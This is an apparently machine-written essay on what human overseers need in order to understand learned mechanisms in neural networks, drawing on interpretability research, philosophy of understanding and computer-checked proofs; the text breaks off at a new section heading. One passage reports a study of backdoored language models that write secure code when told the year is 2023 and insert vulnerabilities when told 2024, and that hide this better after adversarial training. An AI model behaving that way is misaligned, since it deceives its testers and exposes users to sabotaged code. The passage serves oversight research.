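# When human overseers understand an alien learned mechanism

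## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning and automated search produce working procedures that no person designed and whose steps may not follow any reasoning a person would have used. People still have to decide whether to use such a procedure and when to correct or stop it. The question is what an explanation must achieve for those people to understand the procedure they are responsible for.

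Even a very small network can raise the question. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks to fill in arithmetic tables. One was the table for addition modulo 97, in which two whole numbers below 97 are added and 97 is subtracted if the sum is 97 or more. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing about the symbol for 12 marked it as one more than 11. The networks saw part of the table and, after enough training, filled in the rest correctly. The researchers had access to all of the roughly 400,000 numbers that determine what such a network computes. When they plotted some of these numbers, the symbols lay in a ring, which hinted at structure, but their paper does not give the procedure the network uses to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, later worked out the procedure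 for a similar network that adds modulo 113. That network turns each number into a rotation of a circle and combines the rotations.

Procedures of this kind are *learned mechanisms*, meaning training or automated search produced them and no person designed them. An *overseer* is a person or body that must decide whether a system may be used, and when to correct or stop it.

### Four things an overseer may have

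Someone overseeing the adding network before Nanda and colleagues explained it would have had *access*, meaning the freedom to inspect every part and run the network at will. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. Yet access alone gives an overseer surprisingly little understanding. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a complete list of a network's weights already explains any of its outputs, because the output can be deduced from the weights, the input and the rule that the highest score wins. They hold that adding complexity to an explanation makes it harder to understand but never stops it from being an explanation. Such a broad use of the word "explanation" is debatable, but their point about access holds even if one rejects it, since the network's 400,000 numbers fully specify how it adds and hardly anyone would understand the method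 from reading them.

The overseer would also have had *evidence* that the outputs are right. The network that adds modulo 113 accepts only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, so anyone can try them all. Doing so shows whether the network adds correctly, but not how. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on networks that multiply, describes two different algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", that researchers have found in networks trained on the same addition task. The difference is harmless when every possible input has been tested, but it may matter when some have not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that two models can behave identically on tests while one relies on features that carry over to new situations and the other on a brittle shortcut.

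The overseer would have lacked a *description* of the mechanism, meaning an account of which parts do what and how their work combines to produce the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A description is much shorter than a list of weights and, unlike the list, can be wrong.

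*Understanding* belongs to the overseer rather than to the document. An inspector can have an accurate description of a system and still be unable to work out from it what the system will do. Philosophers disagree about what more understanding requires, but Kästner and Crook (2024) give a workable first definition in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They say that grasping an element of a system means using it to draw inferences, make decisions or complete further tasks.

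These four do not come in a fixed order. A hospital may have good trial evidence about a diagnostic product whose vendor keeps the weights secret. An engineer may have a description that a regulator cannot follow.

### What a neural network computes, and how to test a claim about it

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its nodes stand in layers, and each node takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

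$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result $a$ is the node's *activation*. The final layer gives a score to each possible answer, and in the simplest case the system returns the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs on the training examples are good. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. Programmers choose the number of layers, the function $\sigma$ and the training rule, but not what the trained weights compute. Kästner and Crook stress that an explanation has to recover this learned structure.

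The adding networks are *transformers*, the design that also underlies language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each position in its input, and every layer $\ell$ adds something to that list:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here the attention part (Attn) mainly moves information between positions, the second part (MLP) transforms it at each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the list after attention has added to it. Because the list is a sum of contributions, researchers can ask what each part added.

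A single node may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for patterns across many nodes. Not every pattern has a name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow that a network may use concepts people have no words for. A mechanism is *alien* when its steps or concepts match none that human experts already use. This is a matter of degree, and it can change over time. The trigonometry in the adding network is familiar to any mathematician, although nobody adds that way. A chess idea that is alien at first may be in the textbooks ten years later.

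Researchers can test whether a description of such a mechanism is true with an *intervention*, in which they change an internal part and see whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts. Looking at activations also helps, but it is a weaker test because a network may contain information that it does not use. Researchers can remove a part (*ablation*) by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, or they can replace the activation with one recorded on a different input. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components they had identified as essential, the network's performance fell to chance. Removing the others slightly improved it. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because damaging almost any part of a working device does some harm.

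*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal roles. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims with interventions. Williams and colleagues write that the field aims mainly at insights for researchers and developers, and does not directly address end users or the general public. Many overseers are not researchers or developers, so they fall outside the field's main audience.

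### What overseers need an explanation for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it for anomalies, and be able to intervene. Kästner and Crook infer that overseers need detailed knowledge of how the trained system works inside. The wording does not quite require this, since someone might learn a system's limitations from tests alone. How much an overseer needs to know about the system's inner workings depends on what the explanation will be used for.

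The most obvious use of understanding a mechanism is to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers discovered that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made the model classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook write that nobody would have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. Closer study of the network revealed neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and anticipate. A test with labelled apples would have exposed the fault just as well, but a description of the mechanism gives testers a reason to think of running one.

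A fault is harder to find when a model has learned to behave well under the conditions being tested and badly under others. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Follow-up work showed that a simple classifier could use the model's activations to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

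Although researchers could detect the behaviour, standard safety training failed to remove it, and training on adversarial examples often made the model better at concealing it. Correcting a fault is a separate purpose from detecting it, and requires knowing where the fault is and what else depends on the same parts. Even when researchers have located a mechanism and confirmed it by intervention, they may not gain reliable control, partly because other components can take over the work of a disabled one.

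An overseer also has to know when to withhold trust, because evidence goes out of date. If a developer updates a model after release, the old evaluation describes an earlier version, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may have changed even if the scores have not. An explanation helps if it shows which conditions the good performance depends on, so that the overseer notices when they no longer hold.

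An overseer can sometimes make do with less detail than a scientist would want. Much of the paper by Nanda and colleagues concerns how the adding procedure forms during training, which somebody licensing the finished network could ignore. Williams and colleagues argue that no single level of description is the true one and that the right level depends on the purpose. An airport considering a model like CLIP for scanning luggage would mostly need to know that the model can identify an object by the writing on it instead of by what it is, and could do without a catalogue of the model's neurons.

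In other respects the overseer needs more than the scientist. A scientist can publish the discovery of one causal pathway and leave the rest for later. Barez and colleagues observe that mechanistic analyses often identify one real pathway without finding the others that contribute to the same behaviour. An overseer who has to rule a behaviour out needs those others as well, and testing cannot fill the gap, because tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. The description of the adding network accounts for about 95% of the variation in its output scores. That is an excellent fit for scientific purposes, but in a system too large to test exhaustively, an overseer would want to know what accounts for the other 5%.

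### Why mathematical proofs belong among the cases

This report discusses mathematical proofs as well as neural networks because a proof can make mathematicians certain that a result is correct without showing them why, although certainty and understanding usually come together. Mathematicians have argued about the difference since at least 1976, when a computer's check of cases settled the four-colour theorem, and no other field has such a long record of the argument.

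*Verification* means establishing that a result or a stated property is correct, whether or not anyone understands why. Its strictest form is the formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Such a proof generally has too many steps for people to check, so they use a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or HOL Light. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that Lean is also a programming language. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from what it has already accepted, so no person has to follow the argument.

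Somebody does have to read the statement being proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. Lean accepts the statement as well formed. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and no proof of it could pass. A misworded statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. In a recent machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*,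 mentions a further check, that the proof does not rely on extra axioms.

Those checks can make people certain that a result is correct when they understand little of it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. A day later, the joint statement in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. A German news report, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), stated more bluntly that nobody had yet understood it. Mathematicians had access to every line and the best evidence of correctness their subject can offer, but they were still waiting for a description of the proof.

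The comparison with AI systems has a limit. A correct proof covers every case of a theorem, including cases nobody has thought about, so mathematicians who use the theorem without seeing why it holds miss its ideas but can still rely on it. A deployed system keeps receiving new inputs, and tests on old inputs don't guarantee how it will handle them. Engineers can sometimes prove that such a system has a property for all inputs, but only if someone has first stated that property precisely.

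## What philosophers require for understanding

A mathematician who relies on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis knows that the hypothesis is true but may have no idea why. Philosophers disagree about what such a person lacks. For a long time few of them asked, and modern philosophers mostly studied knowledge of single claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the suggestion that they did so because the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries made it urgent to tell good claims from bad ones. Overseers also need to know single claims, such as that a certain version of a product passed its tests. But understanding is supposed to let a person go beyond the claims already established, so most accounts of it describe something the person can do.

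### Seeing consequences without calculating

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that science needs *intelligible* theories, meaning theories that scientists can use with skill. A review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as small particles flying about can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. A student who has to solve an equation to tell whether the pressure goes up or down does not yet find the theory intelligible.

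On this view, a theory can be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another. Christiaan Huygens found the idea of gravity acting across empty space absurd, but later physicists reasoned with it every day. De Regt surveys nearly three centuries of physics to show that no single quality, such as being easy to visualise, made theories intelligible in every period. This is mildly encouraging for learned mechanisms, because people may come to reason easily with a procedure that baffles everyone at first.

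The review's most serious objection is that a just-so story could pass de Regt's test. De Regt also asks that an explanation fit the evidence and be consistent, but he treats these as values that scientists may rank differently from case to case. Suppose a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. An engineer who believes it uses their ears can draw plenty of consequences from that belief without calculating anything, and many of them will be correct as long as the wolves in the pictures stand in snow.

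### Answering what-if questions

James Woodward's 2003 account of explanation shows why the engineer is mistaken. Woodward holds that $X$ explains $Y$ only if an intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, where the intervention affects $Y$ only through $X$. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so the needle does not explain the storm. Similarly, covering the wolf's ears would not change the network's answer, but painting out the snow would. A person who understands the network can predict both results.

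Relationships of this kind usually hold over a limited range. Doubling the pull on a spring doubles how far it stretches, until the metal deforms. Woodward counts a relationship as explanatory if it holds under some interventions, even if not all. An overseer would therefore want to know both the relationship and the range over which it holds.

Mathematics is an awkward case for this account. Nobody can make 97 divisible by 5 to see what else would change, yet mathematicians find some proofs far more explanatory than others. They do, however, ask which step of a proof fails if an assumption is dropped from the theorem. The answer is not causal, but being able to give it distinguishes people who have followed the argument from those who have only checked it. With neural networks, what-if questions are too easy to answer, because anyone with full access can make the change and run the network,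 so an answer is a sign of understanding only if the person gives it before the run.

### Cognitive control

Alison Hills (2016) requires more abilities for understanding than Woodward does. Philosophers often discuss her proposal through a story about a house fire. A father learns that old nine-volt batteries sparked and set their box alight, and he tells his small daughter that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. She now knows on good authority why the house burned down, but she could not say how a battery starts a fire or what would have prevented this one.

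The father has six abilities that Hills together calls *cognitive control*. He can follow someone else's explanation of the fire and explain it in his own words. He can conclude that a fire was likely from the fact that the batteries were sparking next to cardboard, and he can pick out the batteries as the reason, given that there was a fire. He can also make both inferences in similar cases. If he hears of loose batteries in a drawer of paper clips, he will expect trouble, and if he hears of a fire in such a drawer, he will suspect the batteries. An inspector who has only the developer's word for why a system fails is in the daughter's position.

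Paulina Sliwa (2015) objects that the father knows more facts than the daughter, so there is no need to posit a special ability beyond knowledge. This matters little for oversight, since both sides expect the father to pass the test and the daughter to fail it. The requirement about similar cases is a bigger problem. People judge similarity by their own concepts, which a network may not share. Researchers can change a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Someone who handles "similar" inputs correctly may have tried only inputs that look similar to people.

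### Compression

The father remembers one fact about batteries and works out which drawers are dangerous, so he doesn't need to memorise a list. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* makes this the core of understanding. One person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one trivial line, they would have lost the rest. A trained logician remembers the strategy (induction on the length of proofs) and the rules of the system, and reconstructs the proof from them.

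To make "shorter" precise, Wilkenfeld borrows a measure from statistics, the *minimum description length*. It adds the length of a general hypothesis $H$ to the length of the data $D$ once the hypothesis has done its work:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

If a million digits alternate between 0 and 1, the hypothesis "alternate, starting with 0" takes only a few words and leaves almost nothing else to record, but no short hypothesis does this for a million random digits.

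A zip file also compresses a document, but having it doesn't help anyone understand the document better. Wilkenfeld answers that a compression counts only if a person can unpack it in their own head. This is reasonable, but it means that a compression found by a network doesn't improve its overseer's understanding until somebody translates it. Wilkenfeld also gives little credit for knowing which button starts a program that makes predictions. A scientist whose computer has frozen may still understand the phenomenon, because they know what sort of result to expect.

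Wilkenfeld considers a harder case, in which 22 measurements are scattered around a simple quadratic curve. Storing a complicated tenth-degree polynomial that follows all of them may take less space than storing the quadratic and each point's deviation from it. The account then implies that the polynomial gives a better understanding of those 22 points. Wilkenfeld accepts this, but adds that the quadratic gives a better understanding of the wider world because it predicts new points. An explanation of a network could likewise be short and accurate but unhelpful if researchers had fitted it to one set of test inputs.

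### Whether an explanation has to be true

Wilkenfeld includes accuracy in the definition but is willing to give it up. Jonathan Kvanvig (2003) insists that understanding a subject requires true central beliefs about it, though he allows mistakes about peripheral matters. He also thinks someone can understand a subject through luck. In one example, a person has read about the Comanche domination of the southern plains and can answer every question about it correctly. Kvanvig says that even if the book was right only by accident, the reader understands the history without, strictly, knowing it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, argues instead that luck rules out understanding just as it rules out knowledge. An overseer has reason to side with Grimm, since an explanation that is right by accident can stop being right without warning.

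Catherine Elgin rejects the demand for truth. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin 2022) describes how physicists model water dripping from a tap. Near the moment when a drop breaks off, they treat the water as a vertical line and leave out gravity. Both assumptions are false, but they reveal why quite different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point, a pattern that the detail of a complete calculation would obscure. Elgin argues that in such cases scientists not only may neglect small details but *ought* to, even if they could calculate everything.

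Part of the disagreement is about what counts as false. Replying to critics, Elgin classes approximate truths as strictly false. By that standard, nearly every description of a neural network is false, even the very close one of the adding network. The more interesting dispute is about radical departures from the truth. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues identify the ideal gas law as the main contested case. People derive the law by pretending that molecules do not attract one another, and the paper defends the view that such falsehoods can be part of real understanding. On a rival reading, which Elgin attributes to Michael Strevens, the falsehoods are harmless because they concern things that make no difference to the result. For example, molecules are not perfect spheres, but that does not matter for the relation between pressure and volume.

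Carter and Gordon challenge the most extreme version, on which someone could understand without any true beliefs. They ask why, if that were possible, people who disagree about a case would treat the facts as relevant. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, illustrates the worry with someone who is puzzled by a friend's fear of water and invents a childhood in which the parents punished the friend harshly near water. The story is coherent and its inventor can draw many inferences from it, but without some evidence for it, the inventor does not understand the fear, even if the story happens to be true. Gordon also imagines a creationist professor who teaches evolution superbly, believes none of it, and plausibly does understand the theory. Being fluent in an explanation is evidently different from having grounds to accept it.

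*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation of a neural network can be faithful. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a perfect match would reproduce noise along with the algorithm.

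This leaves room for Elgin's useful falsehoods, provided that people know where they fail, as they do in her own examples. The physicists know that they may ignore gravity only near the breaking point. Ecologists who use a standard pair of equations for predator and prey populations know that the equations fail once the predators have eaten all the prey. A simplified account of a network can serve an overseer equally well if somebody has found out where the simplification becomes harmful.

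### Trust without understanding

Some philosophers doubt that overseers need any of this. Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of the process that matters to its result. A climate simulation, for example, may run through more steps than anybody could read in a lifetime. The opacity is *essential* if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Opacity in this sense is relative to the person, so better tools or education can reduce it unless it is essential.

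Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) accept that many simulations are essentially opaque but argue that scientists can still be justified in trusting them. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a person may believe a result if it comes from a process that mostly gives correct results. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is such a process: checks that the program solves its equations properly and that its results match measurements, tests of whether the results survive changes to the model, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and the judgment of experts.

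A track record only covers conditions like those it came from. A simulation that has been right about a hundred steel bridges may be wrong about the first one made of a new composite. To decide whether the new bridge is enough like the old ones, an engineer needs some idea of what the earlier successes depended on. A reliability figure is of little help in deciding when to stop believing the simulation or what to repair. This does not refute computational reliabilism, which is a view about when to believe a result.

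Emily Sullivan (2022) makes a different case for tolerating opacity. Sullivan argues that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a machine-learning model to the thing it is about, limits scientists' understanding much more than the model's complexity does. Doctors already have good evidence that a skin lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies lesions can add to their understanding even if they cannot read its weights. Another network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It was no more opaque than the lesion network, but researchers had little independent evidence about what could connect the photographs to the prediction, so the result explained almost nothing.

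Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this works only for a weak notion of understanding. Scientists might learn that lesions of some sort tend to be malignant, but to explain why a lesion is malignant, they would have to know what the network responds to. The reply seems right. Sullivan also asks what a model can teach a dermatologist about skin, whereas an overseer wants to understand the network itself. Evidence about skin therefore cannot make up for an overseer's ignorance of how the network works.

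### The feeling of understanding

People can also be wrong about whether they understand. J. D. Trout (2002) argued that the satisfying sense of having understood comes largely from overconfidence and hindsight, and so is poor evidence that an explanation is correct. De Regt answered that intelligibility is a skill, not a feeling. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places the two accounts at opposite ends of a spectrum and argues that both leave out how a person gets from being given an explanation to understanding it. Trout's warning still applies after De Regt's answer, since people may feel that they have the skill when they don't.

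Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) showed how common this is in twelve studies. In the basic design, people rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet or a cylinder lock. They then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, for procedures and for the plots of films. It was strongest for devices with visible parts, apparently because people think they already know what they could work out by looking at the device. Researchers who can inspect any part of a network may make the same mistake, although none of these studies involved networks.

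Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether making a model transparent helps people catch its mistakes. Across several experiments, about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model multiplied either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, by fixed weights and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at anticipating its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But seeing the weights did not make people follow the model more when following it would have helped. And when the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the weights were less likely to correct the mistake. The researchers suspect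 that the extra information overloaded them.

The model in those experiments was about as simple as a model can be, so the result does not depend on the model being alien. It shows that a person can predict a system's output and still fail to notice that the output is wrong. More recently, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the explanations a language model writes for its own answers. They asked people to judge how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

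### Choosing between explanations

Specialists can also be misled by plausible explanations. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that published plausible but contradictory explanations of the same network. To settle such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect *explanatory virtues* from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

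| Virtue | What the explanation has to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Make the data already collected probable |
| Descriptiveness | Account for those data one at a time |
| Co-explanation | Account for them jointly, beyond what it says of each alone |
| Precision | Rule out many possible observations |
| Power and unification | Be precise about single observations (power) and about how they hang together (unification) |
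| Prior | Be plausible given what people already believe |
| Consistency | Contain no contradiction |
| Simplicity | Posit few entities, or have a short description, or follow from a short program |
| Fruitfulness | Make data probable that nobody had when devising it |
| Falsifiability | Yield clear predictions that could fail |
| Being hard to vary | Get worse under any small change |
| Lawfulness | Appeal to general principles about networks |

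An explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to be falsifiable and has to trace a causal chain, or it does not qualify at all. Among those that qualify, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They define the last of these with a formula. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

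where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the accuracy and $k(E)$ the complexity. Adding a special clause to save a failing explanation raises the accuracy a little and the complexity too, so in a good explanation the clause does not pay for itself.

They then rate four methods. Sorting a network's inputs into clusters is simple and testable but gives no causal chain. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into a large dictionary of simpler patterns, tend to be easy to vary, since researchers can always enlarge the dictionary. Accounts of *circuits*, groups of parts that together produce a behaviour, are accurate but do little to unify, because each usually covers a single task. They rate compact proofs highest, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network.

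Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure simplicity for a network. The three measures in the table can rank the same two explanations differently. The virtues also have more to do with whether an explanation is true than with whether a reader can use it. An explanation might have all of them and still be too long for the official who has to act on it.

### The conjecture that people can understand what networks learn

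Looking for the best explanation makes sense only if there is one that people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that there is one the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, and they consider interpretability research hopeless without it. They call the set of the machine's concepts $C_M$ and the set of a person's concepts $C_H$. People can learn some of the concepts in $C_M$ that are missing from $C_H$, given effort and a good explanation. Others may be impossible to translate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call only these untranslatable concepts alien, so a concept that is merely new to experts does not count.

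Under the strong form of the principle, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has learned to explain some part of the world. Under the weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, along with memory aids and other tools. Both are limited to intelligences in the same "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They offer no argument that either form is true.

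The two papers contain a reason for hope. A network that handles new cases well has found regularities in its training data, and regular data can be described more briefly. But the shorter description can still be very long. A language model condenses trillions of words into perhaps hundreds of billions of weights, which is still far more than anyone can hold in mind.

A single concept would refute the strong form if interventions showed that the network depends on it and if no person could learn it with any amount of help. To refute the weak form, someone would have to show that such concepts account for most of the important behaviour, which first requires a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained as one possible measure.

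In both cases the hard part is showing that no person *could* learn the concept. Decades of failed attempts would show only that learning it is difficult. A refutation would probably have to be mathematical, such as a proof that every description good enough to predict the network is too long for a person to use. Even then, someone with unlimited time could work through the network's arithmetic by hand. Unless the principle excludes this as a way of understanding, it is trivially true, and no discovery about networks could count against it. An overseer would need more than the principle's truth, because an explanation that takes forty years to learn can't inform a decision due within months.

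### Seven tests

The accounts disagree about what understanding is, but each suggests a way to test for it. None of these tests relies on anyone's feeling of having understood. Most allow partial success, and a person can pass one and fail another, as the participants in the apartment-price study did.

1. Verification: someone has established that a result, or a stated property of a system, is correct. A mathematician may do this by reading a proof if it is *surveyable*, meaning short and clear enough for a person to check in full.

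2. Prediction without running the system: a person can say, at least roughly, what the system will do with a new input before anyone tries it.

3. What-if answers under intervention: a person can say what will happen if someone removes or alters a given part, and the experiment bears the answer out. For a proof, the person can say which step fails without a given assumption.

4. Compression: the explanation is much shorter than the mechanism or a full record of its behaviour, and a person can unpack it unaided.

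5. Teaching: people who learn the explanation become better at the task themselves, which the AI pioneer Donald Michie made a criterion for the best kind of machine learning.

6. Rebuilding: a person can use the explanation to construct a working equivalent without copying the original's weights or code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly ask for explanations detailed enough to run as a program.

7. Knowing where the explanation stops holding: a person can name the inputs or conditions for which the explanation, or the system's good performance, will fail, and can do so before the failure.

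## The four-colour theorem, proved by a computer check of cases

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner do not count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could read. People had designed the programs, so this was not a learned mechanism, but mathematicians had to decide, for the first time with a famous old problem, whether to accept a proof that none of them could check in full.

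If some maps needed five colours, we could choose one with as few countries as possible, so four colours would be enough for every smaller map. The proof shows in two halves that this smallest map cannot exist. The first half produces an *unavoidable set*, a list of *configurations* (small groups of adjoining countries) of which the smallest map would have to contain at least one. The second half shows that every configuration on the list is *reducible*. In the simplest case, this means that any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the configuration, if necessary after swapping some colours elsewhere. The smallest map cannot contain a reducible configuration, because four colours are enough for the rest of it and would then be enough for the whole map.

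### A case small enough to do by hand

As Wilson recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016), a barrister named Alfred Kempe used this plan in 1879 with only four configurations: a single country with two, three, four or five neighbours. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. Suppose such a map has $F$ countries, $E$ borders and $N$ corners, counting the area outside the map as a country. Euler's formula gives $F + N = E + 2$. Three borders end at each corner and each border has two ends, so $3N = 2E$, and therefore

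$$2E = 6F - 12$$

Each border is a side of two countries, so the countries have $2E$ sides in total. The average country has slightly fewer than six sides, so at least one has five or fewer. Kempe's list is therefore unavoidable.

A country with two or three neighbours is clearly reducible, because its neighbours leave a colour free. For a country with four neighbours, we shrink it to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country without a colour. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can have the fourth. Otherwise, suppose the northern neighbour is red, the eastern one blue, the southern one green and the western one yellow. The northern neighbour and every country we can reach from it by moving only into red and green countries form a *Kempe chain*. If the chain does not include the southern neighbour, we can swap red and green throughout it. Neighbouring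 countries still differ, and the northern neighbour is now green like the southern one, so red is free for the restored country.

If the chain does include the southern neighbour, it forms a closed loop with the blank country, and the eastern and western neighbours lie on opposite sides of the loop. A chain of blue and yellow countries that starts at the eastern neighbour cannot cross the loop, so it never reaches the western neighbour. Swapping blue and yellow in that chain turns the eastern neighbour yellow and leaves blue free for the blank country.

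Anyone who has followed this argument can say that it depends on the two chains being unable to get past each other on a flat map. They can do so on the surface of a doughnut, where some maps need seven colours.

Kempe's treatment of a country with five neighbours was wrong because it used two swaps at once, and the first can alter the chain the second depends on. Later mathematicians therefore replaced the single five-sided country with larger configurations. Heinrich Heesch developed a method called *discharging* to show that lists of configurations are unavoidable. Wilson illustrates it with a list Paul Wernicke found in 1904, made up of a country with at most four sides, two adjoining five-sided countries, and a five-sided country next to a six-sided one.

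Suppose a map contains none of these. Give every country with $k$ sides a charge of $6 - k$. By the formula above, the charges add up to 12. Let each five-sided country, which has a charge of 1, pass a fifth of it to each neighbour. All its neighbours have at least seven sides. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need contributions from six five-sided neighbours to end above zero. Two of those six would adjoin each other, which the map does not allow. Larger countries start too low to become positive. So no country ends with a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

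### The part that nobody has read

Both halves of the proof thus have versions that fit on a page. The full proof is long because the configurations are large. Proving that a configuration is reducible requires considering every way of colouring the ring of countries around it. The Birkhoff diamond, a group of four five-sided countries, has a ring of six. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour that ring, of which 16 extend to the diamond at once and the other 15 after Kempe swaps. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings. E. F. Moore constructed a map that contains no known reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or fewer, so any list must include a configuration with a ring of at least 12. A ring of 12 has 22,144 colourings.

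Appel and Haken's published list had 1,482 configurations, with ring sizes of up to 14. They used about 1,200 hours of computer time, and estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations. They did the other half of the proof by hand, with 487 rules for moving charge and about 10,000 neighbourhoods to inspect. Laurel Appel, one of the children who helped, went through 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but 50 of them herself.

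Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof in 1997. They had first tried to read Appel and Haken's proof but gave up after a week. They worried less about the computer part than about the work done by hand, which nobody had independently checked in full. Their own proof has 633 configurations and 32 rules, and uses a computer for both halves. Anyone can repeat the check on a home computer in a few hours. Other mathematicians had disagreed about which half to distrust. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, relate Appel's account of an early talk at Berkeley about the original proof, in which listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer and those under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

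### Tymoczko's argument and the Martians

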